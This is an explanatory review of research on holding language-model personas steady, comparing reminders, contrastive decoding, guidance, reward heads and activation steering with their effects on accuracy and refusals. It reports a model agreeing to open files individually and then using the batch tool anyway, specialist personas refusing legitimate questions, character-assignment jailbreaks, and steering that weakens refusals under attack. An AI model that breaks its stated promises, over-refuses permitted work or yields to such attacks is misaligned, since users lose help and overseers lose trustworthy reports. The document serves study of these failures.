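The model's earlier replies can also outweigh a reminder. In a separate experiment with 50-turn conversations, Llama 3 70B obeyed a rule 77.5% of the time when its earlier replies had all followed it and the user had stated it only once. When all its earlier replies had broken the rule, it obeyed 16.1% of the time, and repeating the rule in every user message raised this only to 31.4%. Reminders should therefore work best before the model has broken the rule many times. However, these are older models,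 and the rules were in the user's messages, not in a system prompt.

### Where the instruction goes

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed a model to check a set of files by opening them one at a time, although it also had a tool for processing them in a batch. Shin varied the position of this instruction over 192 sessions and measured compliance as the share of files the model opened individually. Compliance was 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when Shin repeated it.

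The 39-point gap is between the best and worst positions, so it doesn't measure what developers considering reminders need to know, which is how much repeating an instruction adds when it is already in the system prompt. Position explained 8.9% of the variation in compliance, compared with 35.8% for how Shin framed the request, for example as urgent or as coming from a senior auditor. The experiment also tested a working procedure rather than a persona, so the percentages may not apply to a tutor's manner.

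On this task, a single correction sent partway through restored the procedure in all 30 sessions that used the default framing. But a model's promise to comply is poor evidence that a reminder has worked. In all ten sessions of another of Shin's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually, then used the batch tool anyway.

### Reminders of a goal

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on models that played customers of a shop or an airline. Each customer had a profile and a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift by comparing the model's next-token probabilities, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, for the same conversation:

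D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)), over every possible next token y

Reminders lowered the average D, which is 0 when the two models agree completely, by 6% to 12% in three open models. A judge model's ratings of the customers rose more, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The ratings are probably the better guide, because D counts any difference from GPT-4.1 as drift, including harmless differences in wording.

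Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at a stable level, and that reminders lower this level. To estimate it, they fitted the line

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

and took −a/b, the point where the expected change is zero. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. But b would be about −1 even if D only bounced randomly around a fixed average, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Most of their estimates are close to that. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a b of −2.44, which would make each deviation 1.44 times as large at the next turn, in the opposite direction, and so leave no stable level at all. In Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The ratings are therefore better evidence for reminders than the theory is.

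### What about the task?

Leins and colleagues did not measure task performance, so their study cannot show a trade-off. They also did not measure how natural the conversations were, and over-focus would probably appear there first. For example, a student who had just reread a list of symptoms might recite them instead of answering the friend's question.

Dongre and colleagues came closer, because their test environment can check whether a customer's request succeeds. But they kept the shop or airline agent's replies fixed and reported no success rates. Their judge also gave a single rating for how well the customer matched the profile and progressed towards the goal, so a gain in one could have hidden a loss in the other.

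The 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues is more useful here because it compared split-softmax with a baseline of repeating the system prompt. Future tests will also need a neutral message for comparison, because when Ding and colleagues inserted an anchor prompt into coding sessions, it improved obedience to format rules no more than an unrelated exchange did.

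## What is gained and lost by amplifying the system prompt's effect on word choice?

Contrastive decoding changes the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, whereas reminders add text to the conversation. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a moderate setting helped five models follow format rules slightly better and made simulated weak students get more sums wrong, as intended. At twice that setting, four of the five models followed the rules less well than with no amplification, and all five got more sums wrong even when told to be good at maths.

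### Two runs of one model

At each step, the software runs the same model twice on the same conversation. One run has the persona's system prompt, and the other has the default assistant's prompt. Each run gives every token a logit, z, and Dong and colleagues combine the two:

new logit = z_persona + a · (z_persona − z_default)

Here a is the control strength, also called system prompt strength. At a = 0, the model behaves as it would with the persona prompt alone. The software picks a token using the new logits, adds it to both runs and repeats the process.

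After softmax, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

new probability ∝ p_persona × (p_persona / p_default)^a

The method therefore favours words that the persona prompt makes more likely and penalizes words that it makes less likely.

Suppose a student asks a Socratic tutor for the answer, and the reply can begin only with "What" or "The". The probability of "What" is 0.20 under the tutor prompt and 0.02 by default. At strength 1, the weight of "What" is 0.20 × (0.20 / 0.02), or 2.0, and the weight of "The" is 0.80 × (0.80 / 0.98), or 0.65. Dividing by the total gives "What" a probability of about 0.75, which rises to about 0.97 at strength 2.

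The same amplification can also cause mathematical errors. Suppose the tutor later has to write a digit. By default, the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.98, and the tutor prompt happens to lower this to 0.90. If one wrong digit is the only competitor, the right digit's probability falls to 0.62 at strength 1 and 0.23 at strength 2. The method amplifies both the changes that express the persona and those that are merely side effects of the prompt.

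Amplification is especially risky with very unlikely words. A word with a probability of 0.001 under the persona and 0.00001 by default would rise to about 0.91 at strength 2. The original form of contrastive decoding, which compares a strong model with a weak one, guards against this by discarding any token whose probability under the strong model is too far below that of the most likely token (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Dong and colleagues' formula has no such cut-off.

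### The same method on a different scale

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, had already brought a nearly identical method to language models from image generation. Their formula starts from the default run:

new logit = z_default + g · (z_persona − z_default)

Substituting g = 1 + a gives Dong and colleagues' formula, so guidance at strength 3 is the same as system prompt strength 2, provided both use the same prompt for the default run. Sanchez and colleagues usually contrasted a prompt with no prompt, but in a test with a chatbot they contrasted it with the chatbot's default system prompt, as Dong and colleagues later did.

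Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older technique that used a separate classifier to score how well an image matched its description. It calculates a similar score from the model's own probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p_persona / p_default is proportional to the probability that the persona prompt was in use, given that the word appeared. Guidance therefore favours words that reveal the persona, and these can include words that are distinctive of a Socratic tutor but don't make the tutoring better.

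In the chatbot test, people compared replies written with and without guidance, at strengths from 1 to 6. Guidance worked best at strength 3, where 75% of votes favoured the guided reply for following the system prompt and 52% favoured it for relevance to the user's question. Relevance did not decline until strength 4. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that strength 3 clearly improved adherence to the system prompt without reducing relevance. But there were only 611 votes, about 100 per strength, so the 52% could easily be off by 10 points. Relevance also doesn't guarantee that a reply is correct.

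Their coding and maths tests amplified the task prompt rather than a persona, and strong guidance lowered accuracy in both. A small coding model solved 11.0% of problems in one attempt without guidance, 11.8% at strength 1.1 and 8.6% at strength 2. On maths problems, strong guidance kept answers in a valid format, but fewer were correct.

### The price of a second run

Running the model a second time for contrast roughly doubles the computation for every token. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, timed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 24.4 milliseconds per token normally and 49.1 with the contrasting run. Memory use barely changed, because both runs use the same model. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training with guidance, notes that few language-model systems use guidance when generating text.

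Somebody with twice the computing budget could run a larger model instead of amplifying the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size on nine standard tasks. They found no significant difference on five, and each approach did better on two of the other four. Those tasks did not involve personas, though, and a larger model will not necessarily hold a persona better.

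*DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on to imitate the two-run method in one run, which removes most of the extra computation. With the add-on, Gemma-2-9B generated text at 96% to 99% of its normal speed. The training covers guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2, where values below 1 weaken the prompt's usual effect. It stops at 2 because the two-run method produces less coherent text above that. This limit corresponds to a strength of 1 on Dong and colleagues' scale.

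*Persona Switch* (2026) uses the two runs for a different purpose. At each step, it compares the model's output with and without a persona and keeps the one in which the model is more confident. This is meant to produce better answers, but a tutor that dropped its role whenever the default assistant was more confident would often reveal the solution.

### Format rules at three strengths

Dong and colleagues measured strict accuracy on IFEval's format rules at strengths 0, 1 and 2:

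| Model | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

All five models improved at strength 1. At strength 2, Llama lost some of its gain, and the others fell below where they started. These rules are part of the system prompt, so amplifying its effect too strongly made the models worse at following it. Dong and colleagues suggest that strong amplification disrupts a model's ability to write coherent, well-structured text.

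The average gain at strength 1 is 3.1 points, or 1.7 without Llama, although Dong and colleagues state 5.2 in their text. The two models with the lowest starting scores gained least, although they write that such models benefited most.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than those averages suggest. In another experiment, apparently on Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers phrased the same rules in five ways. Accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at strength 1. The wording used for the main results gave the highest accuracy without amplification and the lowest with it, so the table probably understates how much this model could gain from amplification. Amplification seems most useful when a prompt is badly worded for the model, although rewording the prompt would take much less compute than a second run.

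### Refusing the wrong questions

A second benchmark, OffTopicEval, gives the model a specialist role, such as medical assistant, and tests whether it answers questions in its field and refuses others. Some of the off-topic questions are designed to trick it into answering. Dong and colleagues tested 21 roles, each with 50 questions inside its field and 50 outside it.

The researchers' table shows that acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models as strength rose, although they write that it "remains stable or even increases". In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 98.9% to 72.5% and then to 43.9% at strength 2, where the specialist refused more than half of the questions it was meant to answer. Later in the paper, they acknowledge this decline and try replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour: "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every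 question regardless of your role".

| Llama-3.1-8B contrasted with | Strength | Answers questions in its field | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

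A model can improve its scores in the refusal columns just by refusing more often, so it helps to compare how often it answers questions in its field and plain off-topic ones. Without amplification, Llama answered 98.9% of the former and 82.1% of the latter, a difference of 17 points. The difference grew to 33 points at strength 1 and shrank to 25 at strength 2. Amplification at strength 1 therefore made Llama more selective, but increasing it to strength 2 mainly made Llama refuse more often. The benchmark's combined score is nearly the same at both strengths, at 49.9 and 49.0.

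Using the overly helpful assistant as the contrasting prompt worked much better than the default on plain questions. At strength 3, Llama refused about as many off-topic questions as it did at strength 1 with the default contrast, while still answering 96% of those in its field. But it refused very few trick questions, and in the other four models refusals of them fell below the starting level. Dong and colleagues claim a particular advantage on trick questions, but their figures show the opposite. The choice of contrasting prompt matters as much as the strength, and neither prompt was better for everything.

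### When is a wrong answer a success?

A wrong answer is a failure for a specialist or tutor persona, but it is part of the role for some other personas. For example, trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, who are of little use if they know everything.

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Dong and colleagues later adapted. Each model answered school maths problems without a persona, as a strong student, and as a weak student. One-sentence descriptions of the two students produced identical outputs, so the researchers wrote detailed ones. In these, the weak student makes careless errors, lacks confidence, struggles with mental arithmetic and gets anxious. The strong student is told to make no mistakes.

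OpenAI's o1 scored at least 99% in every role, but it acted differently as a weak student, often making an error and then correcting it. A judge model rated the contrast between the two student roles at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. Someone looking only at accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that o1 had ignored the persona.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.0% without a persona, 97.7% as a strong student and 74.0% as a weak one. When the researchers asked it to check its reply against the persona and revise the reply, the weak student's score fell to 27.0% and the strong student's stayed the same. A follow-up prompt can therefore sometimes have a large effect without visible damage, but it barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and did nothing for o1. Adding a racial background to the description raised Claude's weak-student score to between 88% and 91%, with or without the revision.

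Dong and colleagues applied contrastive decoding to both students. Each cell gives accuracy at strengths 0, 1 and 2:

| Model | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0%, 89.5%, 83.0% | 88.0%, 46.5%, 30.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5%, 90.0%, 75.5% | 91.0%, 31.5%, 11.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0%, 96.5%, 83.0% | 94.5%, 44.5%, 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5%, 75.5%, 65.5% | 43.0%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
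| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0%, 88.0%, 81.5% | 19.0%, 13.0%, 10.5% |

Both students are needed because a method that reduced the model to gibberish would also lower the weak student's scores, so only a drop in the strong student's scores is clearly damage.

Comparing the strong and weak students gives a rough estimate of how much of the weak student's drop in accuracy comes from damage rather than the persona. At strength 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's strong student kept 82% of its original accuracy. The same proportional loss would have taken the weak student from 91% to about 74%, but it fell to 11%. Damage may therefore account for around 17 points of the 80-point drop, and the persona would account for the remaining 63. At strength 1, damage would account for only 2 or 3 points of a 60-point drop. The estimate assumes that amplifying the two prompts does equal damage, which may not be true.

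On these figures, strength 1 is the better choice for most of the models. It halved Qwen-2.5-32B's score as a weak student without lowering its score as a strong one. Raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowered Llama's score as a strong student by another 10 points and didn't change its score as a weak one. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still fails to follow the prompt.

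A Socratic tutor should be judged by the same standard as the strong student. It withholds answers but needs to know them, so if it made the strong student's extra mistakes, it would be a worse tutor no matter how well it kept asking questions.

### A weak student is not a random one

Dong and colleagues treat lower scores for the weak student as better. By that standard, 11% is better than 31.5%, but a real pupil who struggles with maths might get half the problems right. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were testing whether models follow instructions, not whether the students were realistic.

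*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares models with pupils on a Norwegian reading test. The pupils averaged 68.7%, while the strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored close to 98% when told to be fifth-graders. Improvements in models have therefore not solved the problem of matching the pupils' level. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did, which is a good reason to distrust any measure that rewards low scores without checking where the errors come from.

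Realistic errors follow a pattern, but *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that models playing students often solve the problem anyway or insert a mistake at a step the real learner would get right. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying what the student knows and which misconceptions they hold, so that the simulation can avoid both expert knowledge and random noise. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls consistency with such a profile throughout a conversation "cognitive fidelity". Contrastive decoding could make a model follow a profile more closely, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether the model's errors resembled a real student's.

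A test of reading level shows that one amplification strength doesn't suit every persona. Models were told to write as people of different ages, and the school grade needed to read each text was estimated and compared with a target. As a six-year-old, Qwen-2.5-14B wrote at grade 8.2 without amplification and 6.6 at strength 2, still well above the target of grade 2. With a detailed prompt for an 18-year-old, the same strength overshot, taking the text from 2.4 grades above the target to 2.9 below.

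### Adding a trained score for each word

Contrastive decoding measures how a system prompt changes word choice, but not whether the change satisfies the prompt. SyRuP, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds a trained estimate of that:

1. The training data are about 65,000 pairs of replies to the same request. One reply fits the system prompt, and the other was written for a different system prompt, so it may be perfectly good in itself.
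2. The researchers attach a reward head, a small network that compares the text so far with the system prompt and scores each possible next token. They train it to give the fitting reply a higher average score, without changing the model's own weights.
3. While the model writes, the software considers only its ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest total:

total = z_persona + 0.05 · reward + 2 · (z_persona − z_neutral)

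The last term is contrastive decoding at strength 2, with a neutral prompt as the default. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they met the system prompt's requirements. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Method | Judge's score | Time per token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 3.25 | 24.4 ms | 2.9 GB |
| With reward head | 3.43 | 25.5 ms | 3.1 GB |
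| With contrast | 3.68 | 49.1 ms | 3.0 GB |
| With both (SyRuP) | 3.95 | 53.0 ms | 3.1 GB |

The reward head gave a smaller gain than the contrast but added only 4% to the running time, compared with the contrast's 102%. Most of the extra work comes beforehand, because each model needs its own trained head. It is also easy to set the head's weight too high. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the score to about 2.1, well below the unaided score.

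Much of the improvement may not be specific to the persona. Kim and colleagues also scored each reply against the requirements of other system prompts written for the same request. With those requirements, SyRuP's advantage over the ordinary model shrank from 0.70 to 0.46 points, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. This suggests that the replies became better in general, or that the different prompts asked for similar things.

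On IFEval, SyRuP raised the share of prompts on which the same model obeyed every rule from 31.5% to 41.2%. OPAD, a purely contrastive method, reached 37.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference from SyRuP. SyRuP had a clearer advantage when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, obeying every rule 25.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for OPAD and 6.5% for the model alone. But on a set of long Chinese conversations, SyRuP did better than the model alone on individual replies and worse at sustaining success over a session, scoring 4.4% compared with 6.8%. Li and colleagues had also found that guidance worked much better in the first round than later.

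All of these tests measure how well the model follows its instructions. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the model still answered maths or factual questions correctly, so it is unclear whether the reward head prevents the kind of damage that Dong and colleagues found in their strong students.

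## Can editing a model's activations hold a persona without lowering its scores?

Activation steering can keep a model in its default assistant persona with little or no loss on standard tests. The evidence for other personas is weaker, because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay level while its writing becomes incoherent or it becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

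Unlike contrastive decoding, activation steering doesn't need a second run of the model. It usually adds a fixed vector to the activations, which takes very little extra computation.

### Finding a persona's direction

The usual way to find a persona's direction is to record activations at one layer while the model writes with the persona and without it, then subtract the averages:

v = average activation with the persona − average activation without it

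Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their procedure has three steps, as Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues explain in *Steering at the Source* (2026):

1. Five pairs of system prompts tell the model either to show a trait or to avoid it.
2. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 replies.
3. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other.

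The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of replies have in common, such as the subject of the questions, but it keeps any consistent difference between them. If a model's Socratic replies are also shorter than its ordinary ones, the direction will partly represent brevity.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for Socratic replies and (1, −1) for direct answers. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection p = h · v measures how far an activation h lies along v. It is 4.8 for the Socratic average and −0.2 for the direct one.

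### Adding and capping

The simplest form of steering adds the same amount of v at every token, with s as the control strength:

h ← h + s · v

Capping acts only when the projection leaves a set range. With a minimum of τ, the rule is:

h ← h + max(0, τ − p) · v

If the projection is below τ, it rises to τ. Otherwise, it stays the same. The table shows both rules applied to two activations, with s = 2 and τ = 4.

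| Original activation | Projection | After adding | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 4.6 | (6.2, 3.6), projection 6.6 | (5, 2), projection 4.6 |
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (3.2, 2.6), projection 4.0 | (3.2, 2.6), projection 4.0 |

Both rules have the same effect on the second activation, which had moved towards direct answers. Adding also pushes the first activation, which needed no correction, well past the Socratic average of 4.8.

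A similar rule can set a maximum to limit an unwanted trait. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls a minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum, but the main study of capping a persona used a minimum.

### Holding the assistant in place

For *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues collected replies from three open models playing 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered 240 questions with each, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers also collected replies to the same questions from the default assistant. A judge model identified the replies that fully played the role. The Assistant Axis, calculated separately at each layer, is

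axis = average for the default assistant − average over the fully played roles

The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most. It was similar to the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. These models' personas therefore seem to vary mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

Lu and colleagues tested capping in two of the models. They had to change several layers at once to get a useful effect, so they tried different ranges of layers and different minimums. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, which was close to the assistant's average.

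That is a fairly strict limit. If the assistant's activations spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below it, so the cap would change those too, though often only slightly. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, says capping changes activations only when they leave their normal range, but in practice it may be less selective.

To test the cap, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign a character in order to get harmful answers. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article about the study, gives these results:

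| Model | Layers capped | Harmful replies, no cap | Harmful replies, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 65% | 33% |

These figures amount to a fall of about 50%, as in Anthropic's summary, although *The Assistant Axis* reports nearly 60%. Without the assigned characters, the models gave harmful answers to the same questions at most 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore removed about half of the attacks' effect and left the models far less safe than in ordinary use.

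The capped models kept roughly their original scores on all four capability tests: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school maths problems) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Qwen's score rose from 81% to 83% on GSM8K, and Llama's rose from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench. These gains may well be noise, since scores were 2% to 3% lower when Lu and colleagues ran their evaluations with different software. They also chose the layers and the minimum using the same attacks and tests, so new attacks and tests might show a slightly worse trade-off.

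Capping also helped in a few long conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, while the capped model expressed doubt. A model's position on the axis depended more on the latest user message than on its previous position. Capping suits this pattern because it checks every token, and a single emotional message can move the model a long way.

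### Why other characters are harder

The default assistant persona is easier to hold than an unusual character. Developers train models to solve maths problems and follow instructions as the assistant, so pushing a model back towards that persona shouldn't make it worse at either. Technical questions and well-defined tasks also tend to keep a model near the assistant end of the axis, so the cap probably had little to correct on most test questions.

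None of the four tests involves playing a character. Anthropic reports that steering models towards the assistant made them more resistant to role-play prompts, so a cap could also weaken a persona that a company wants. The effect may be limited, because in one replayed conversation the capped Qwen still accepted its assigned role and refused or redirected only the harmful requests.

The axis is also too coarse for a Socratic tutor. In Llama, "tutor" was one of the five most assistant-like roles on the main direction along which roles differed, so a tutor that began to give away answers might not move along the axis at all. The Socratic tutor persona would need its own direction, built from replies that guide students and replies that solve the problem for them.

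Steering a model away from the assistant persona doesn't reliably strengthen an assigned character either. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary roles, such as researcher and lawyer. Mild steering made the models more likely to adopt a role fully, but strong steering often produced a mystical or theatrical manner. For example, a user asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger. With mild steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer, but with stronger steering it wrote about praying to the god of the code.

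### Steady MMLU scores and broken text

Researchers can use persona vectors to steer a model towards a particular trait, often with only a small loss on MMLU. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which moderate steering lowered scores by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering made open-ended writing worse.

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six traits, including humour, sycophancy and chronic helplessness. For every trait except hallucination (making things up), MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was so strong that the models' writing stopped making sense.

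They detected the collapse by having GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply's coherence from 0 to 100. Coherence fell sooner and faster when they brought out a trait than when they suppressed one. IFEval scores also fell, but only modestly and at greater strengths. Perplexity was not a reliable warning either. Perhaps errors build up in a long reply because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next, and a multiple-choice answer is too short for this to happen.

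The coherence score also penalizes made-up information and confusion. A model steered to hallucinate therefore loses points for hallucinating, even though that was the goal of the steering, just as a simulated weak student loses points for getting sums wrong.

Izawa and colleagues blame the collapse on where the vector is usually added. The activations that pass between layers combine information from all the earlier layers, so a direction taken from them includes a lot that is unrelated to the persona. In each model, the researchers traced the personas to three attention heads in one layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama). Steering only those heads still produced the traits, with much less loss of coherence. Work on attention to instructions also found that strong changes did less harm in a few well-chosen heads than in all of them.

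### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

At a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared three ways to give a model high levels of each Big Five trait. One was a prompt with examples, another was fine-tuning, and the third was steering. A classifier scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, the average changes across the five traits were:

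| Method | Trait score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | +0.69 | −7 points |
| Fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7 points |
| Steering | +0.39 | −26 points |

Steering did worst on both measures, although Handa and colleagues say it "occupies a middle ground". Its MMLU losses ranged from 3 points for openness to 45 for agreeableness.

Lost knowledge alone can't explain the largest losses. A model that knew nothing could still score about 25% on MMLU by guessing, so it would have to start at about 70% to fall by 45 points. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which is more than three times the size of Gemma-2-2B. More likely, the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers had the models write out replies and used another model to extract the answers, so an incoherent reply would probably count as wrong.

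These results are a reason not to steer a small model too hard, but they are weak evidence about steering in general. The main results don't include steering for the study's larger model, Llama-3-8B, where prompting lowered the MMLU score by at most 4 points. Still, the comparison gives anyone who only needs a broad personality trait a good reason to try a prompt first.

### Steering only when it seems useful

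PERSONA-FLOW, a method from February 2026, changes the strength of steering from one reply to the next. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the persona vectors procedure to find directions for the Big Five traits. The method then has two steps:

1. Before each reply, the model reads the persona's description and the user's message, and chooses a strength from −2 to 2 for each trait.
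2. The software ignores strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, adds up the other vectors in proportion to their strengths, and applies the total while the model writes.

In one scenario, the persona is a food truck owner who receives an invitation while struggling to keep up with customers, so the reply should sound overwhelmed. Without steering, the model politely considered the invitation. After PERSONA-FLOW reduced conscientiousness, the reply began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you."

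On MMLU, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in the three models tested. But the models set the steering strength close to zero for those questions, so the result mostly shows that the method can turn steering off, not that steering is harmless while it is on. Turning it off has the same drawback for a tutor as PRISM's gate.

The dialogue tests are more informative because steering was active. In 800 scenarios with six models, a judge preferred the steered replies overall in 73% to 91% of comparisons. On depth and relevance, which are closer to task performance, the judge preferred them in only 48% to 61% of comparisons, and slightly less than half the time for two of the models. So steering made the replies fit the persona much better but had little consistent effect on the quality of their content.

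Steering also changes some traits much more than others. At a steering strength of 2, the score for carelessness rose from 3 to 96 out of 100, while self-interest rose only from 8 to 21. Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training makes some traits harder to induce. On a separate personality test, their steering scored 9.60, only slightly higher than the 9.43 for a prompt with detailed trait descriptions. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39.

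### Attention drawn away from the question

Steering can make a model overlook text it needs. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a form of steering that changes only the vector q, which an attention head compares with each token's vector k. Adding λ · r to q changes the score of token j, before the softmax, by

change in score = λ · (r · kⱼ) / √d

Adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output, so steering changes a head's attention only when it shifts some tokens' scores more than others. Suppose a head in a tutoring model gives 80% of its attention to a student's equation, and steering lowers the equation's scores by 2 relative to all other tokens. The equation's share falls to 35%. The tutor may sound more Socratic, but this head now passes on less information from the equation.

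Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens, and found that stronger steering more often drew attention away from them. Removing every part of r that changes the relative scores restored performance on other tasks but largely eliminated the steering, because this kind of steering works by moving attention.

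Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that move attention from the focus tokens to the rest. Suppose r is (2, 1), and the focus tokens' keys differ from the others by (−1, 0). Ignoring the scaling by λ and √d, steering lowers the focus tokens' attention scores by 2 relative to the others. SKOP changes r to (0, 1), which leaves the balance between the two groups unchanged, though the second entry can still move attention within each group. SKOP does this only in the attention heads where the problem is worst.

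The remedy cut the loss of task performance to between a fifth and a seventh of its former size and kept more than 95% of the steering effect. The results suggest that it also helps when a model has to find information in a long text, which would matter for a tutor late in a session. But it does not transfer directly to persona vectors. Adding a vector between layers changes the queries, the keys, the copied information and the neurons all at once, so there is no single term to correct.

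### Steering can weaken refusals

Steering towards a trait that seems unrelated to safety can make a model easier to attack. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (August 2026) tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven test conditions, six of which used a known type of attack.

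| Model | No steering | Steering | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Most of the harm appeared only when somebody was also attacking the model. Steering raised the success rate of plain harmful requests by about 1 point in the two Qwen models and 8 points in Llama. A developer who tested a persona with ordinary requests could easily miss the problem.

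Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that controls refusals, but removing it from the steering vector helped only a little. Li and Kasneci instead trained a new direction, u, with a length of 1, and removed that:

new vector = v − (u · v) u

They then restored the vector's original length. They trained u to bring back refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended trait and not adding refusals of harmless requests. The new vectors had, on average, 88% to 113% of the original effect, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose by at most about 4 points.

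The harm these vectors do to safety can therefore be largely separated from their intended effect, but this must be done carefully. When the researchers dropped both restrictions in one test, the model refused about 50 percentage points more of the harmless requests and lost the trait. In the two Qwen models, attacks were also less successful with the corrected vectors than with no steering, so the method adds some caution as well as undoing damage. The main tests did not use fictional characters or tutors, whose vectors might overlap with refusal in other ways.

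Persona vectors can also change refusals when developers use them during training. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would teach it that trait. This reduces how much training shifts the weights toward the trait, and the developers remove the vector afterwards. Two researchers who developed persona vectors recommended this method because it preserves MMLU accuracy.

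In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked that advice by fine-tuning three models with different amounts of steering. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. Refusals changed much more. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

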